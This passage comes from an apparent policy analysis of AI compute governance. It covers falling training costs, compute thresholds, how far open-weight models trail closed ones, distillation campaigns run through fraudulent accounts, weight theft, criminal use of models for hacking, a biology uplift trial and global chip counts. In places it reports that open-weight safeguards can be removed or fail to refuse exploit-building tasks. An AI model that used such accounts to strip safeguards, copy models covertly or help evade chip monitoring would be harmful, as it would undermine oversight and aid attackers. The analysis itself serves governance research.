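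The chip figure hardly affects the result. Using Epoch AI's newer figure of 1.49 brings the three-year cost to $1.1 million. The value of a matters far more. With a = 2, the bottom of Ho's range, the capability still costs $4.9 million after three years. With a = 10 it costs $39,000, and with a = 50 about $300, which is not credible. Ho has a similar doubt about his own best guess. GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold yearly gain would make the later model's methods a million times more efficient, yet the two designs don't look that different.

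### Whether the gains reach small budgets

The example also assumes that a better method helps equally at every scale, and there is now experimental evidence against this. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) took a small Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and swapped out its modern components one at a time. They measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same accuracy. Most changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the changes together, including the move from the older LSTM design, made training 7.9 times more efficient, compared with the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the separate gains. After adding other innovations from the literature, they could account for less than a 100-fold gain at small scale between 2012 and 2023, compared with the standard estimate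 of 22,000-fold.

They then trained Transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes. The Transformer's advantage grew with compute, from about 6 times at 10^15 FLOP to 26 times at 3 × 10^16. They extrapolated to the compute that a typical notable model used by 2023, which was well below that of the largest runs, and found a total gain of 3,360 times. On a logarithmic scale, 88 per cent of that gain came from the switch to Transformers and the "Chinchilla" rule for dividing compute between a bigger model and more text.

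A developer who stayed small all that time therefore gained much less than the headline figures suggest, since a hundredfold gain over eleven years is only about 1.5 times a year. The two large gains can also happen only once, which is a further problem for the worked example. Switching to a well-proportioned Transformer can't make a capability cheaper if it was first reached with one. If methods stopped improving and only chips got cheaper, the $100 million capability would cost $39 million after three years. Ho calculates from the same experiments that methods improved by about 2.23 times a year at 10^23 FLOP, and that rate combined with cheaper chips would bring the cost down to $3.5 million.

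These experiments were small, however. The largest model had 29 million parameters, and the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude. They also left out improvements in data, which may account for more of the progress. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that developers have mainly learned to train models on better text, though he relies more on experience than on measurements. Good data could help a small developer as much as a large one. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds another reason for caution by suggesting that developers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they were working at large scale. People confined to small clusters might look for different methods.

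Evidence from finished models is also mixed. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examined what the best models achieve for a given amount of pretraining. Using about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026, it fitted a curve to earlier generations and checked it against later ones. The old curve still held on four of six benchmarks, and only mathematical reasoning kept advancing steadily. That is hard to reconcile with a threefold gain every year in all capabilities. It seems plausible that training costs fall several-fold a year for skills that developers are actively working on, but it would be a mistake to apply one rate to every dangerous capability.

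### What DeepSeek-V3 cost

The best-known training cost for a capable model is $5.576 million, from DeepSeek's December 2024 technical report on DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek calculated it by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The chips were H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market.

According to the technical report, this figure covers the official training run and excludes earlier research and trial experiments. It also excludes salaries and the price of buying a cluster. At OpenAI in 2024, experiments used more compute than final runs did. If the same was true of DeepSeek, its compute bill alone was at least double the reported figure. The figure is a fair estimate of what it would cost to repeat the run using DeepSeek's method, much of which is published, but a poor estimate of what it would cost to build the same capability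 from scratch.

In theory, 460 H100s running at half their top 8-bit speed could do all the arithmetic for DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model built on V3, in 100 days, or 1.1 million chip-hours. DeepSeek used 2.8 million chip-hours for V3 alone, so a developer repeating the work should expect to need about 1,200 chips for 100 days. The step from V3 to R1 was cheap by comparison, at $294,000 according to DeepSeek's 2025 paper in *Nature*.

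Two later models indicate roughly what a few million dollars could buy by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released that September, took 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, which would cost about $6 million at V3's cost per operation. At the time, no model had reached the same score on Scher's index with less compute. OpenAI's small open-weight model gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3, and Ho finds that it does substantially better on a broad test of knowledge. That run would cost about half a million dollars at DeepSeek's prices. But OpenAI is a well-funded developer, and gpt-oss-20b may have learned from larger models whose cost this estimate excludes.

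Shah forecast that by the end of September 2026 somebody would match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp with about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly 13 times less than that model used, with an 80 per cent interval from 6 × 10^22 to 10^24. At his central estimate, training would again cost about half a million dollars.

### Wider access and a lasting lead

It is tempting to conclude that cheap training erases the advantage of rich developers. Pilz and colleagues explain why it may not. They write a model's performance p as

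p = f_a(f_h(i)),

where i is the money invested, f_h converts money into operations, and f_a converts operations into performance. When either function improves, two things happen. A given performance needs less investment, which they call the access effect. A given investment also buys more performance, which they call the performance effect.

In one illustration, a large investor, a mid-sized company and an individual are all waiting for efficiency gains to bring "Capability X" within their budgets. The investor gets it first, then the company, and finally the individual, by which time the investor has moved on to something better. In practice, leading developers also raise their spending and keep their best methods secret, so the gap can widen even as everyone improves.

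New dangerous abilities will therefore usually appear first at a few large developers, which overseers can watch, and then spread to people whom nobody is watching. In the worked example, a $1 million developer catches up with a $100 million one in about three years. At Scher's faster rates, it would take more like one or two. Pilz and colleagues want governments and leading developers to use that time to test for dangers and build defences, such as software that finds security holes before weaker models can exploit them. They admit this works badly where attack is much easier than defence. For example, a better protein model may not yield a cure for a toxin that a somewhat worse model helped to design. Some dangerous models may not need a large investor. An early version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10^20 FLOP to train.

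The lead may not last. MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Why “Meek,” Low-Budget Models Could Soon Match High-Budget Performance* (2026) describes research in which a developer with a fixed budget gradually approaches the best models, because each extra dollar brings the leader a smaller improvement. Pilz and colleagues also allow for leaders losing ground once performance approaches a ceiling. The MIT work measures the gap in training loss, a model's average error in predicting text, and even a small gap in loss could decide who wins a contest such as hacking. If the gap closes, though, leaders can no longer count on having better models to defend everyone else.

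### How much research needs a large cluster

Overseers might try to slow the fall in training costs by limiting who has enough chips to do the research. Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute tested this idea on past advances in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025). The paper lists 36 pretraining innovations used in two open-weight models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates from the original papers how much compute each took to develop. The Transformer came out of experiments totalling about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, on one machine with eight chips. Nine of the 36 took negligible compute, mostly because they were faster ways to do the same mathematics.

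Barnett then considered strict limits on researchers' compute. A cap at the amount used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have ruled out only about half of the innovations, as would a cap of eight H100s. The real effect would probably be smaller, because researchers working under a cap would find ways to use less compute.

The study probably understates the compute that research needs. It counts only published experiments, leaving out failures, earlier work and later checks at full scale. Ho cites an OpenAI researcher who says that many ideas look good in small tests and then disappoint in large ones. The study also excludes post-training and unpublished work at closed laboratories. Among innovations that needed appreciable compute, the amount grew 2.5 times a year, and on that trend the median innovation of 2028 would need about 1,000 H100s. A small group can still plausibly invent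 something important, but it may need a larger developer to find out whether the idea works at full scale.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that if old methods become more valuable as clusters grow, restricting research without restricting compute probably won't stop efficiency from improving. Barnett's results suggest that restricting compute alone would still leave much of the research possible. A government that wanted to stop costs from falling would probably have to restrict both.

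### An AI that needs hardly any compute

All of these estimates concern neural networks roughly like today's. Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain for clues to AI safety, argued in 2025 that the most dangerous AI will be of a different kind and need very little compute.

Byrnes's main evidence is the human cortex. It seems to be a fairly uniform learning system, and its design has to fit into a genome of about 25,000 genes that also describes the rest of the body. People invented farming, science and rockets without any change to that design. Byrnes infers that there is a fairly simple learning algorithm that nobody has found yet, and that developers of language models make up for its absence with enormous amounts of data and engineering. Based on his views about what the brain computes, he guesses that a machine with human-level ability could run on something like one gaming graphics card,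 and could even learn from scratch on one. He puts the training compute at a thousandth of GPT-4's or less, which is about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Ten H100s could do that in about 23 days at half their top speed.

He also expects little warning, because he thinks that once such a system does anything impressive, superintelligence might take no more than 30 person-years of further research and arrive within two years. Tens of thousands of actors could then train one, and knowing the location of every giant data centre would help only marginally. He thinks the discovery is probably 5 to 25 years away but says he could be wrong.

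Some reply that, given the money in AI, someone would already have found a method this valuable. Byrnes concedes that technologies with such profit potential seldom stay undiscovered for long, but mentions Bitcoin and wheeled suitcases, which people could have invented much earlier. Others doubt that the brain is simple. One critic counts roughly 100 trillion connections between its neurons. If each corresponds to one 8-bit parameter, the model fills 100 terabytes, and it would take 1,250 H100s just to hold it in memory. Equating a connection with a parameter is crude, as is the guess about the graphics card. Critics also note that several newer designs match the Transformer without clearly beating it, which might mean that most progress comes from scale, or equally that those designs share its limitations.

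Another objection is that language models could get there first, or find the new method themselves. Byrnes doubted that they would ever be more than research tools, and their progress since then counts against that view. This progress doesn't refute his claim that a much cheaper method is possible, and if he is right about that, it would bring the discovery closer. The trends in the table don't settle whether such a method is possible either. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in 2026, he questions the usual account of steady efficiency gains, and he thinks that whatever is true in it reflects language models' dependence on data and compute. His graphics-card estimate is a guess from neuroscience that no working system supports, so it is weak grounds for abandoning chip monitoring now, but the possibility is serious enough that monitoring chips shouldn't be the only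 plan.

### What happens to a fixed threshold

Even without a new kind of AI, a fixed compute threshold covers more models as budgets rise and misses capabilities it once covered as training methods improve. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 and that 81 will exceed 10^26. If training efficiency triples each year, a capability that takes 10^25 FLOP now will take 3.7 × 10^23 in three years. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calculates that a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would need only about 1,000 in 2024. To keep covering a particular dangerous capability, an overseer has to keep lowering the threshold, and must oversee more developers each time.

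The computer scientist Sara Hooker argues in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changing quickly, and that thresholds written into law are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). In a later essay, *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, she points out that some small models outperform much larger ones. For example, Llama-3 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B.

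That example is weaker than it seems because it compares the models' sizes, not their training compute. Llama-3 8B has 22 times fewer parameters than BLOOM, but it used more compute because it trained on far more text. Hooker's argument about what happens after pretraining is stronger. Fine-tuning, which adjusts a finished model for some purpose, typically takes less than 1 per cent of the original compute. Training models to reason had about the same effect on some science and mathematics tests as ten times more pretraining. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for the earlier GPT-4.5 because it focused on post-training a smaller model.

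A user can also use more compute when running the model, by letting it reason for longer or try a problem many times. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviews existing threshold rules and finds that none imposes a duty based on this compute. It suggests that repeated attempts might let a model trained with 10^24 FLOP do what would otherwise require 10^26 FLOP of training.

Measurements suggest a more limited trade-off between the compute used to train a model and the compute used to run it. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compared models on a set of graduate-level science questions. Those trained with about 10^25 FLOP scored 70 per cent using 111,300 tokens, the word fragments in which a model reads and writes. Those trained with a tenth of the compute needed 1.6 million, about 14 times as many. (The paper's summary gives 1.4 orders of magnitude,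 or 25 times, which doesn't match these counts.) Returns from extra tokens diminished in every period studied, and eventually more tokens stopped helping. On a benchmark of scientific programming, the larger of two related models gained five times as much from each extra token as the smaller one. So a poorly funded group can make up for some missing training by running its model longer, but this probably helps least on the hard tasks that most concern overseers.

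*Beyond Training* still describes thresholds as a useful first screen alongside tests of what models can do. That seems about right for new capabilities, which mostly still appear in very large runs, but thresholds offer much less assurance about capabilities that are a few years old. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) calls continued algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, since people can't be made to forget a better method. He thinks compute-based governance would probably become infeasible if one consumer graphics card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. If better methods alone cut the compute needed for a capability that now takes 10^25 FLOP by a factor of three each year, a 100-day run on one card sustaining 10^14 operations a second would be enough in about eight and a half years, ignoring the card's limited memory. With a factor of ten each year,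 it would be enough in about four years.

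## Evidence on getting capability without training a model

A developer with little money can use a model that others have already trained instead of waiting years for training to become affordable. Some of these models are nearly as good as the best, and an account or a downloaded copy costs far less than the cheapest capable training runs, which cost half a million to several million dollars. Training makes sense for a poor actor mainly if it needs an ability that no existing model has, or refuses to rely on a model that others built. What an overseer can see depends on which route the actor takes.

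| Route | What the actor needs | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Renting access | An account | The provider, which receives every request |
| Downloading open weights | A few dozen chips, owned or rented | A cloud company if the chips are rented, otherwise probably nobody |
| Distilling a closed model | Many accounts, and chips to train the copy | The provider of the closed model |
| Stealing weights | Skilled hackers or an insider, then a few dozen chips | The victim, if it detects the breach |

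### How far open-weight models trail

Estimates of the lag between the best open-weight models and the best closed ones range from about two months to about eight. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long ago a public closed model first matched each open-weight model's score on an index that puts models from different years on a common scale. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. It was 64 days behind when Moonshot published the weights in November, and the lag grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open-weight model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

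Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged closed ones by an average of four months, taken over every day from January to late May 2026. It counted an open-weight model as level with an older closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5 per cent of resampled sets of test scores. Requiring a strictly higher score raises the average lag to six months. The average for 2023 to October 2025 was three months, so the choice of rule affects the estimate more than the change over time does.

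Epoch AI thinks its figure may be too low, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones and because closed laboratories don't always release their best models. Government test results also suggest this. Z.ai, the Chinese developer of GLM-5.2, rated its model between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding, but the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that CAISI had written. Overall, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the model about equal to one that OpenAI had released six months earlier. CAISI had estimated that another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, was about eight months behind the US frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

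Open-weight models' lag in hacking ability probably matters most for small groups, because a model can do much of the hacking itself. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models 70 short security tasks and found the open-weight GLM-5.2 about as good as closed models from four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model nearly seven months older. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025, so open-weight models had been catching up on these tests. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a gap of six to seven months for the newer GLM-5.3.

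When AISI and CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July, it reached step 17 of a simulated attack on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models, according to TechInformed. The agencies concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone had directed it and given it initial access. AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders, so the result doesn't show whether K3 could attack a well-defended network.

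Chinese models may be about to fall further behind. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives a forecast of a nine-month lag if American rules on renting chips and new defences against distillation both hold. In November, Kimi K3.1 Pro was much closer than that.

### What it takes to run one

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the blogger scaling01 in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). At one byte per parameter, the file is 2.8 terabytes. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so just storing the model takes 35 of them, which in practice means five standard eight-chip servers. Those 40 chips would draw about 51 kilowatts and cost $80 an hour to rent at the $2 per chip-hour that DeepSeek assumed in its own accounts.

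A user doesn't need to own the servers. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and ran it on cloud machines, as any customer with a payment card and a plausible purpose could. Using the model through someone else's service is cheaper still. AISI estimates that one long attempt at its simulated network attack cost $85 with Claude Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, though DeepSeek's model didn't get as far. Smaller models need less hardware, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a finding from August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year.

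Forty chips are far too few for an overseer of large clusters to notice. That overseer might well have seen Moonshot's training run, but once Moonshot published the weights, anyone could run a copy on chips bought for ordinary purposes. AISI points out that publishing the weights also permanently ends the developer's ability to monitor or ban users, and that users can remove the safeguards. Even when left in place, the safeguards were a weak obstacle. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but never refused on ten tasks that involved building working exploits.

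Tracking clusters still helps show the scale at which a group can run AI. The 58,000 H100s that could train Grok 4 in 100 days could run about 1,450 copies of Kimi K3, while a group with 40 H100s can run one. One copy can serve many requests at once, but a small group can't run as many AI agents as a large company can. A group that rents its chips also leaves a customer record, so customer checks by cloud providers matter here.

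### Distillation on a large scale

Distillation suits companies better than small groups, because the copier needs many answers from the original model and chips to train on them. Nearly all the public figures come from Anthropic. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By September it was accusing seven Chinese developers, including Xiaomi and SenseTime. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) gives the counts for the largest campaigns.

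| Company | Exchanges attributed by Anthropic | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | over 3.4 million | June and July |

Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly three million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. Each account averaged fewer than 860 a day, which one customer's software could easily send, so a provider has to recognize that the accounts are linked. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly used a different method, passing their own customers' live conversations to Claude and training on its replies, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

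Tom's Hardware reports that several leading Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress. Z.ai did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the accusation that it had distilled Claude while developing GLM-5.3. After the February accusations, Fortune (2026) covered a dispute about where standard industry practice begins. Anthropic describes distillation as a common and legitimate method that laboratories use on their own models. It objects to distillation done covertly, through false accounts and against its terms.

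Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and nobody outside Anthropic has published a check of its counts. Even if the counts are right, they measure how much data the companies took, not how much their models improved. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* treats the size of that improvement as the central question.

Evidence on how much distillation matters may come soon. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) estimates that new defenses have cut the data harvested by 90 to 99 per cent. If distillation matters a great deal, Chinese models trained since then should fall further behind. But the United States tightened its rules on renting chips at about the same time, so a longer lag could have either cause.

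These defences would do less against small-scale copying. A campaign a thousandth the size of Alibaba's would involve about 1,600 exchanges a day, which is much harder to tell from ordinary use. Somebody could use those exchanges to fine-tune an open-weight model for one narrow skill, at a small fraction of the cost of training the model from scratch. Nobody has publicly measured how much capability they would gain.

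### Weight theft

A thief who takes a closed model's weights gets the full model without the provider's monitoring. No frontier developer has publicly confirmed losing a leading model this way, but that is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because most AI companies have no duty to report incidents. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by the US think tank IAPS, notes that OpenAI chose not to tell the authorities about a significant breach in 2023. OpenAI had judged that the attacker was acting alone and had no connection to a foreign government.

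The research organisation RAND grades protection from SL1 to SL5 by the attacker it should withstand. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* explains that SL1 protects against hobby hackers and scattershot attacks, and that each higher level assumes an attacker with more focus, skill and money. SL5 would have to withstand the most capable state agencies, which have a thousand or more staff and can run operations lasting years. Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's report, told AI Frontiers that a project needs SL5 only if it is important enough to be a top-priority target for such a state. Most of the project's staff could work under looser rules, since they don't need to read the full weights.

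IAPS drew on 21 experts and concluded that AI data centres are not on track to withstand advanced state attackers. It does think the size of a model's weights gives defenders an advantage, because moving several terabytes out of a building unnoticed is harder than memorising an idea. Connecting the model to the internet weakens this advantage because, according to Nevo, nobody yet has a reliable way to do so and be sure that outsiders can't extract the weights.

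Stealing a model's weights would be much harder for a small group than downloading an open-weight model that is a few months less capable, so theft is mostly a way for states to catch up. The danger from small groups comes later, if the thief leaks or sells the weights, because others can then use the model like an open-weight one even though its developer never chose to release it.

### What criminals and state-linked groups do with AI

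The criminals and state-linked hackers in published threat reports mostly rent access to AI models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a large extortion operation, a North Korean scheme to get jobs by fraud, and a criminal with basic coding skills who sold ransomware that AI had written. The company's September 2026 report, which covers December 2025 to August 2026, includes a suspected Russian espionage campaign that used Claude at nearly every stage of its attacks on Ukrainian officials, soldiers and diplomats. CyberScoop (2026) lists other cases, including break-ins by associates of the criminal group ShinyHunters and a group of Chinese undergraduates who produced software exploits. There were also attempts to develop weapons software and conduct biological research. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*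 (2026) mentions cases tied to Iran and Yemen.

Anthropic's evidence supports the claim that some lone criminals can now do things that used to take a team. This is narrower than Anthropic's conclusion that AI has removed the advantage in skill that state hackers had over lone criminals. Anthropic wrote in the September report that its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it had found, according to WDBO. A broader sample, still limited to people Anthropic caught, covers 832 accounts that it banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 67.3 per cent had used Claude to make offensive tools such as malware, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026).

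Using a model to write malware is very different from developing a model. No criminal gang, extremist group or hacking crew is publicly known to have trained an advanced model. The attackers in these cases relied on one that Anthropic had trained and could stop them from using. The only organisations accused in the September report of using Claude to build rival models are established companies.

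The reports have two large gaps. First, Anthropic sorts misuse into seven areas, none of which is specifically terrorism, so its reports are a poor guide to extremists. Second, a provider can detect misuse only on its own service. A group running GLM-5.2 on rented servers would not appear in any provider's count of banned accounts, so a fall in detected misuse could mean that attackers had stopped or had switched to an open-weight model.

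### A trial with 153 novices

A model can carry out much of a hacking attack itself, but in biology somebody has to do the laboratory work, and it isn't obvious how much a chatbot helps with that. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran the largest public experiment on this question, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The tasks used a harmless virus to model the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half the participants had only the internet, while the others also had the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

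Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it. In the AI group, 69 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 per cent in the other group, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks afterwards and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

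The trial was unlikely to detect a moderate effect on completion. Its designers expected 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to finish. At the completion rate they observed, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. The result makes a very large effect on typical novices unlikely, but it is compatible with a modest benefit or none.

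The trial is a weaker guide to small groups, because participants worked alone and a group gets several tries. About 6 per cent of all participants finished, so if ten such people worked separately, the chance that at least one would finish is about 45 per cent, with or without AI. A group can also recruit somebody with training, as the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo did, and Hong and colleagues suggest that experts may get more out of AI because they can spot its mistakes. But the trial supplied a working laboratory and all the materials, simplified some of the tasks and did not require participants to combine them into one project, so somebody who passed would still have been a long way from making a weapon.

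Models have also improved greatly since August 2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. AI already helps novices much more on biology tasks that need only a computer, raising their accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026). The difference between the two studies suggests that hands-on skill was the main obstacle in mid-2025. Better models may make it less of an obstacle, but nobody has published a comparable laboratory trial with the models of late 2026.

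### Restricted release and its price

A developer that finds a dangerous ability in a new model can release the model in stages. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave first to selected organisations so they could find and fix security flaws in their own software. AISI describes the lag of open-weight models as time for defenders to prepare. For hacking, that lag is four to seven months by AISI's figures.

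Whether a head start of a few months is enough depends on how fast defenders act. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. Finding a vulnerability first doesn't help much if the fix takes weeks to reach users, so faster updates may help as much as a longer head start. They also protect against attackers whom no overseer has identified.

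Restrictions on closed models don't limit access to open ones. The White House's voluntary framework reviews certain closed models for hacking risk but reportedly does not cover open-weight ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Extending restrictions to open-weight models would sacrifice some of their benefits. AISI lists several, including keeping data private, adapting a model to a specific task, relying on a version that no provider can change, and doing safety research that needs access to the weights. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that defences that stop one attack can then stop millions more. Papadatos, who opposes releasing dangerous capabilities openly, replies that a hospital can't change its tactics within a week, as a ransomware crew can.

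Delangue's argument is the stronger one for most models, since a criminal gains little from weights that add nothing to what is already available. That changes when a model would be the first open one with a seriously dangerous ability, because its developer can't withdraw it after release. Developers could test such a model before publication and hold back the weights until defenders have had some months with a closed version. This would delay access for legitimate users, and it would work only if the leading open developers, most of which are Chinese, agreed to it.

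Beijing may impose something similar for its own reasons. Reuters reported in July that Chinese regulators were considering limits on overseas access to the country's most advanced models. In ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, four writers guessed how China would handle a model as capable as Mythos. Three rated a staged release as the most likely outcome or tied for most likely, while the fourth, Irene Zhang, thought the state would most likely keep the model secret. The four put the chance of secrecy at between 10 and 45 per cent. Secrecy would keep the model from criminals but would also prevent foreign overseers from testing it. Zhang thinks a secret model would be easier to hide than a mine or a factory, because satellites can photograph a data centre but can't show which chips are inside, and nobody has a confident estimate of how much AI compute China has.

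## Counts of the world's AI chips, including smuggled ones

Nobody keeps a public register of AI chips, so outsiders estimate how many exist and who has them from business records and the buildings that house them. The estimates are good enough to rank the biggest owners but much less reliable for owners who want to stay hidden. The best evidence of how much less reliable comes from China, where smugglers have brought in large numbers of advanced chips despite US efforts since October 2022 to keep them out.

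### How outsiders count chips

The most complete counts are estimated from sales revenue. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides the revenue that chip designers report by estimated prices, then checks the result against analysts' reports and the few shipment figures that companies publish. A billion dollars of sales means about 33,000 chips at an average price of $30,000, but only 25,000 at $40,000. Most of the estimates are uncertain by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. Epoch AI is most confident about Nvidia, which has published totals for its two main product generations, and least confident about Amazon's Trainium chips.

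Electricity use offers another way to estimate how many chips a company has. OpenAI disclosed that it was using about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes that OpenAI had roughly the same mix of chip models as Nvidia's sales. It divides the 1.9 gigawatts by the power each model draws in a working server and estimates 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. Dividing OpenAI's reported cloud spending by rental prices gives 1.64 million. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, at 384,000 from power and 506,000 from spending. Epoch AI thinks the 1.9 gigawatts covers only computing equipment. If it also included cooling, OpenAI would have had just over a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

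When a developer discloses nothing, analysts estimate its chip count mainly from its data centers. Planning permits and applications for a grid connection show how much power a site is meant to have. Satellite images show how far construction has got, as well as the large cooling units on the roof or beside the halls. An analyst can use the cooling units to work out how much heat, and so roughly how much electricity, the site can handle. The Indiana campus that Amazon built for Anthropic is large enough to be hard to miss. Epoch AI estimates that it held about 700,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, equivalent to 470,000 H100s, and had a capacity of over 600 megawatts.

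### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s had been sold by the end of 2025. Chips take time to install, so perhaps 16 million were running by then, or 12 million if the delay was six months. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the total, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. In the table below, the figures for Google and Meta are Epoch AI's own, and the rest are calculated from its percentages.

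| Owner, end of 2025 | H100-equivalents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 5 million | 25% |
| Meta | 2.3 million | 11% |
| Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle together | about 7 million | 35% |
| Chinese companies, without smuggled chips | about 1.2 million | 6% |
| Everyone else | about 4.5 million | 23% |

The stock has grown a lot since then. It roughly tripled during 2025, and Nvidia's expected 2026 output of 23 million H100-equivalents is larger than everything in the table. If the growth rate has held, the total is now around 60 million, though this is an extrapolation.

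Shares by country are harder to give, because a company's headquarters and its data centres are often in different places. The five American companies' 71 per cent is a minimum for American ownership, but Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* doesn't try to locate the chips, so we can't tell from it how much of that hardware is in the United States. For China, Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* derives a share of about 11 per cent from Epoch AI's data, measured by electrical power. That is nearly twice the 6 per cent in the table, probably largely because the chips Chinese companies can legally buy do less computing per watt.

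These datasets all have gaps. The sales data cover only five designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei), which account for the large majority of AI chips. The ownership data list a significant minority of chips under "Other", without naming the owners. They also credit rented chips to the cloud company rather than the customer, so a developer that rents all its chips doesn't appear. Smuggled Nvidia chips are included in the world total, because Nvidia sold them to somebody, but they are listed under the wrong owner.

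Lists of individual sites miss far more. Epoch AI estimates that its databases of data centres and clusters cover only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's total performance. So if 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025, about 13 to 14 million were at sites that the lists don't include. Most of these probably belong to well-known companies that don't publish a breakdown by building. But researchers look for the largest sites first, so small sites are the least likely to be listed, and nobody has measured how much of the world's capacity they hold.

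A hidden stock of chips wouldn't show up in worldwide totals. At the end of 2025, between four and eight million H100-equivalents had been sold but weren't yet running, so several hundred thousand missing chips wouldn't stand out. To find them, an investigator has to trace individual shipments or spot the building that houses the chips.

### What a hidden stock would draw

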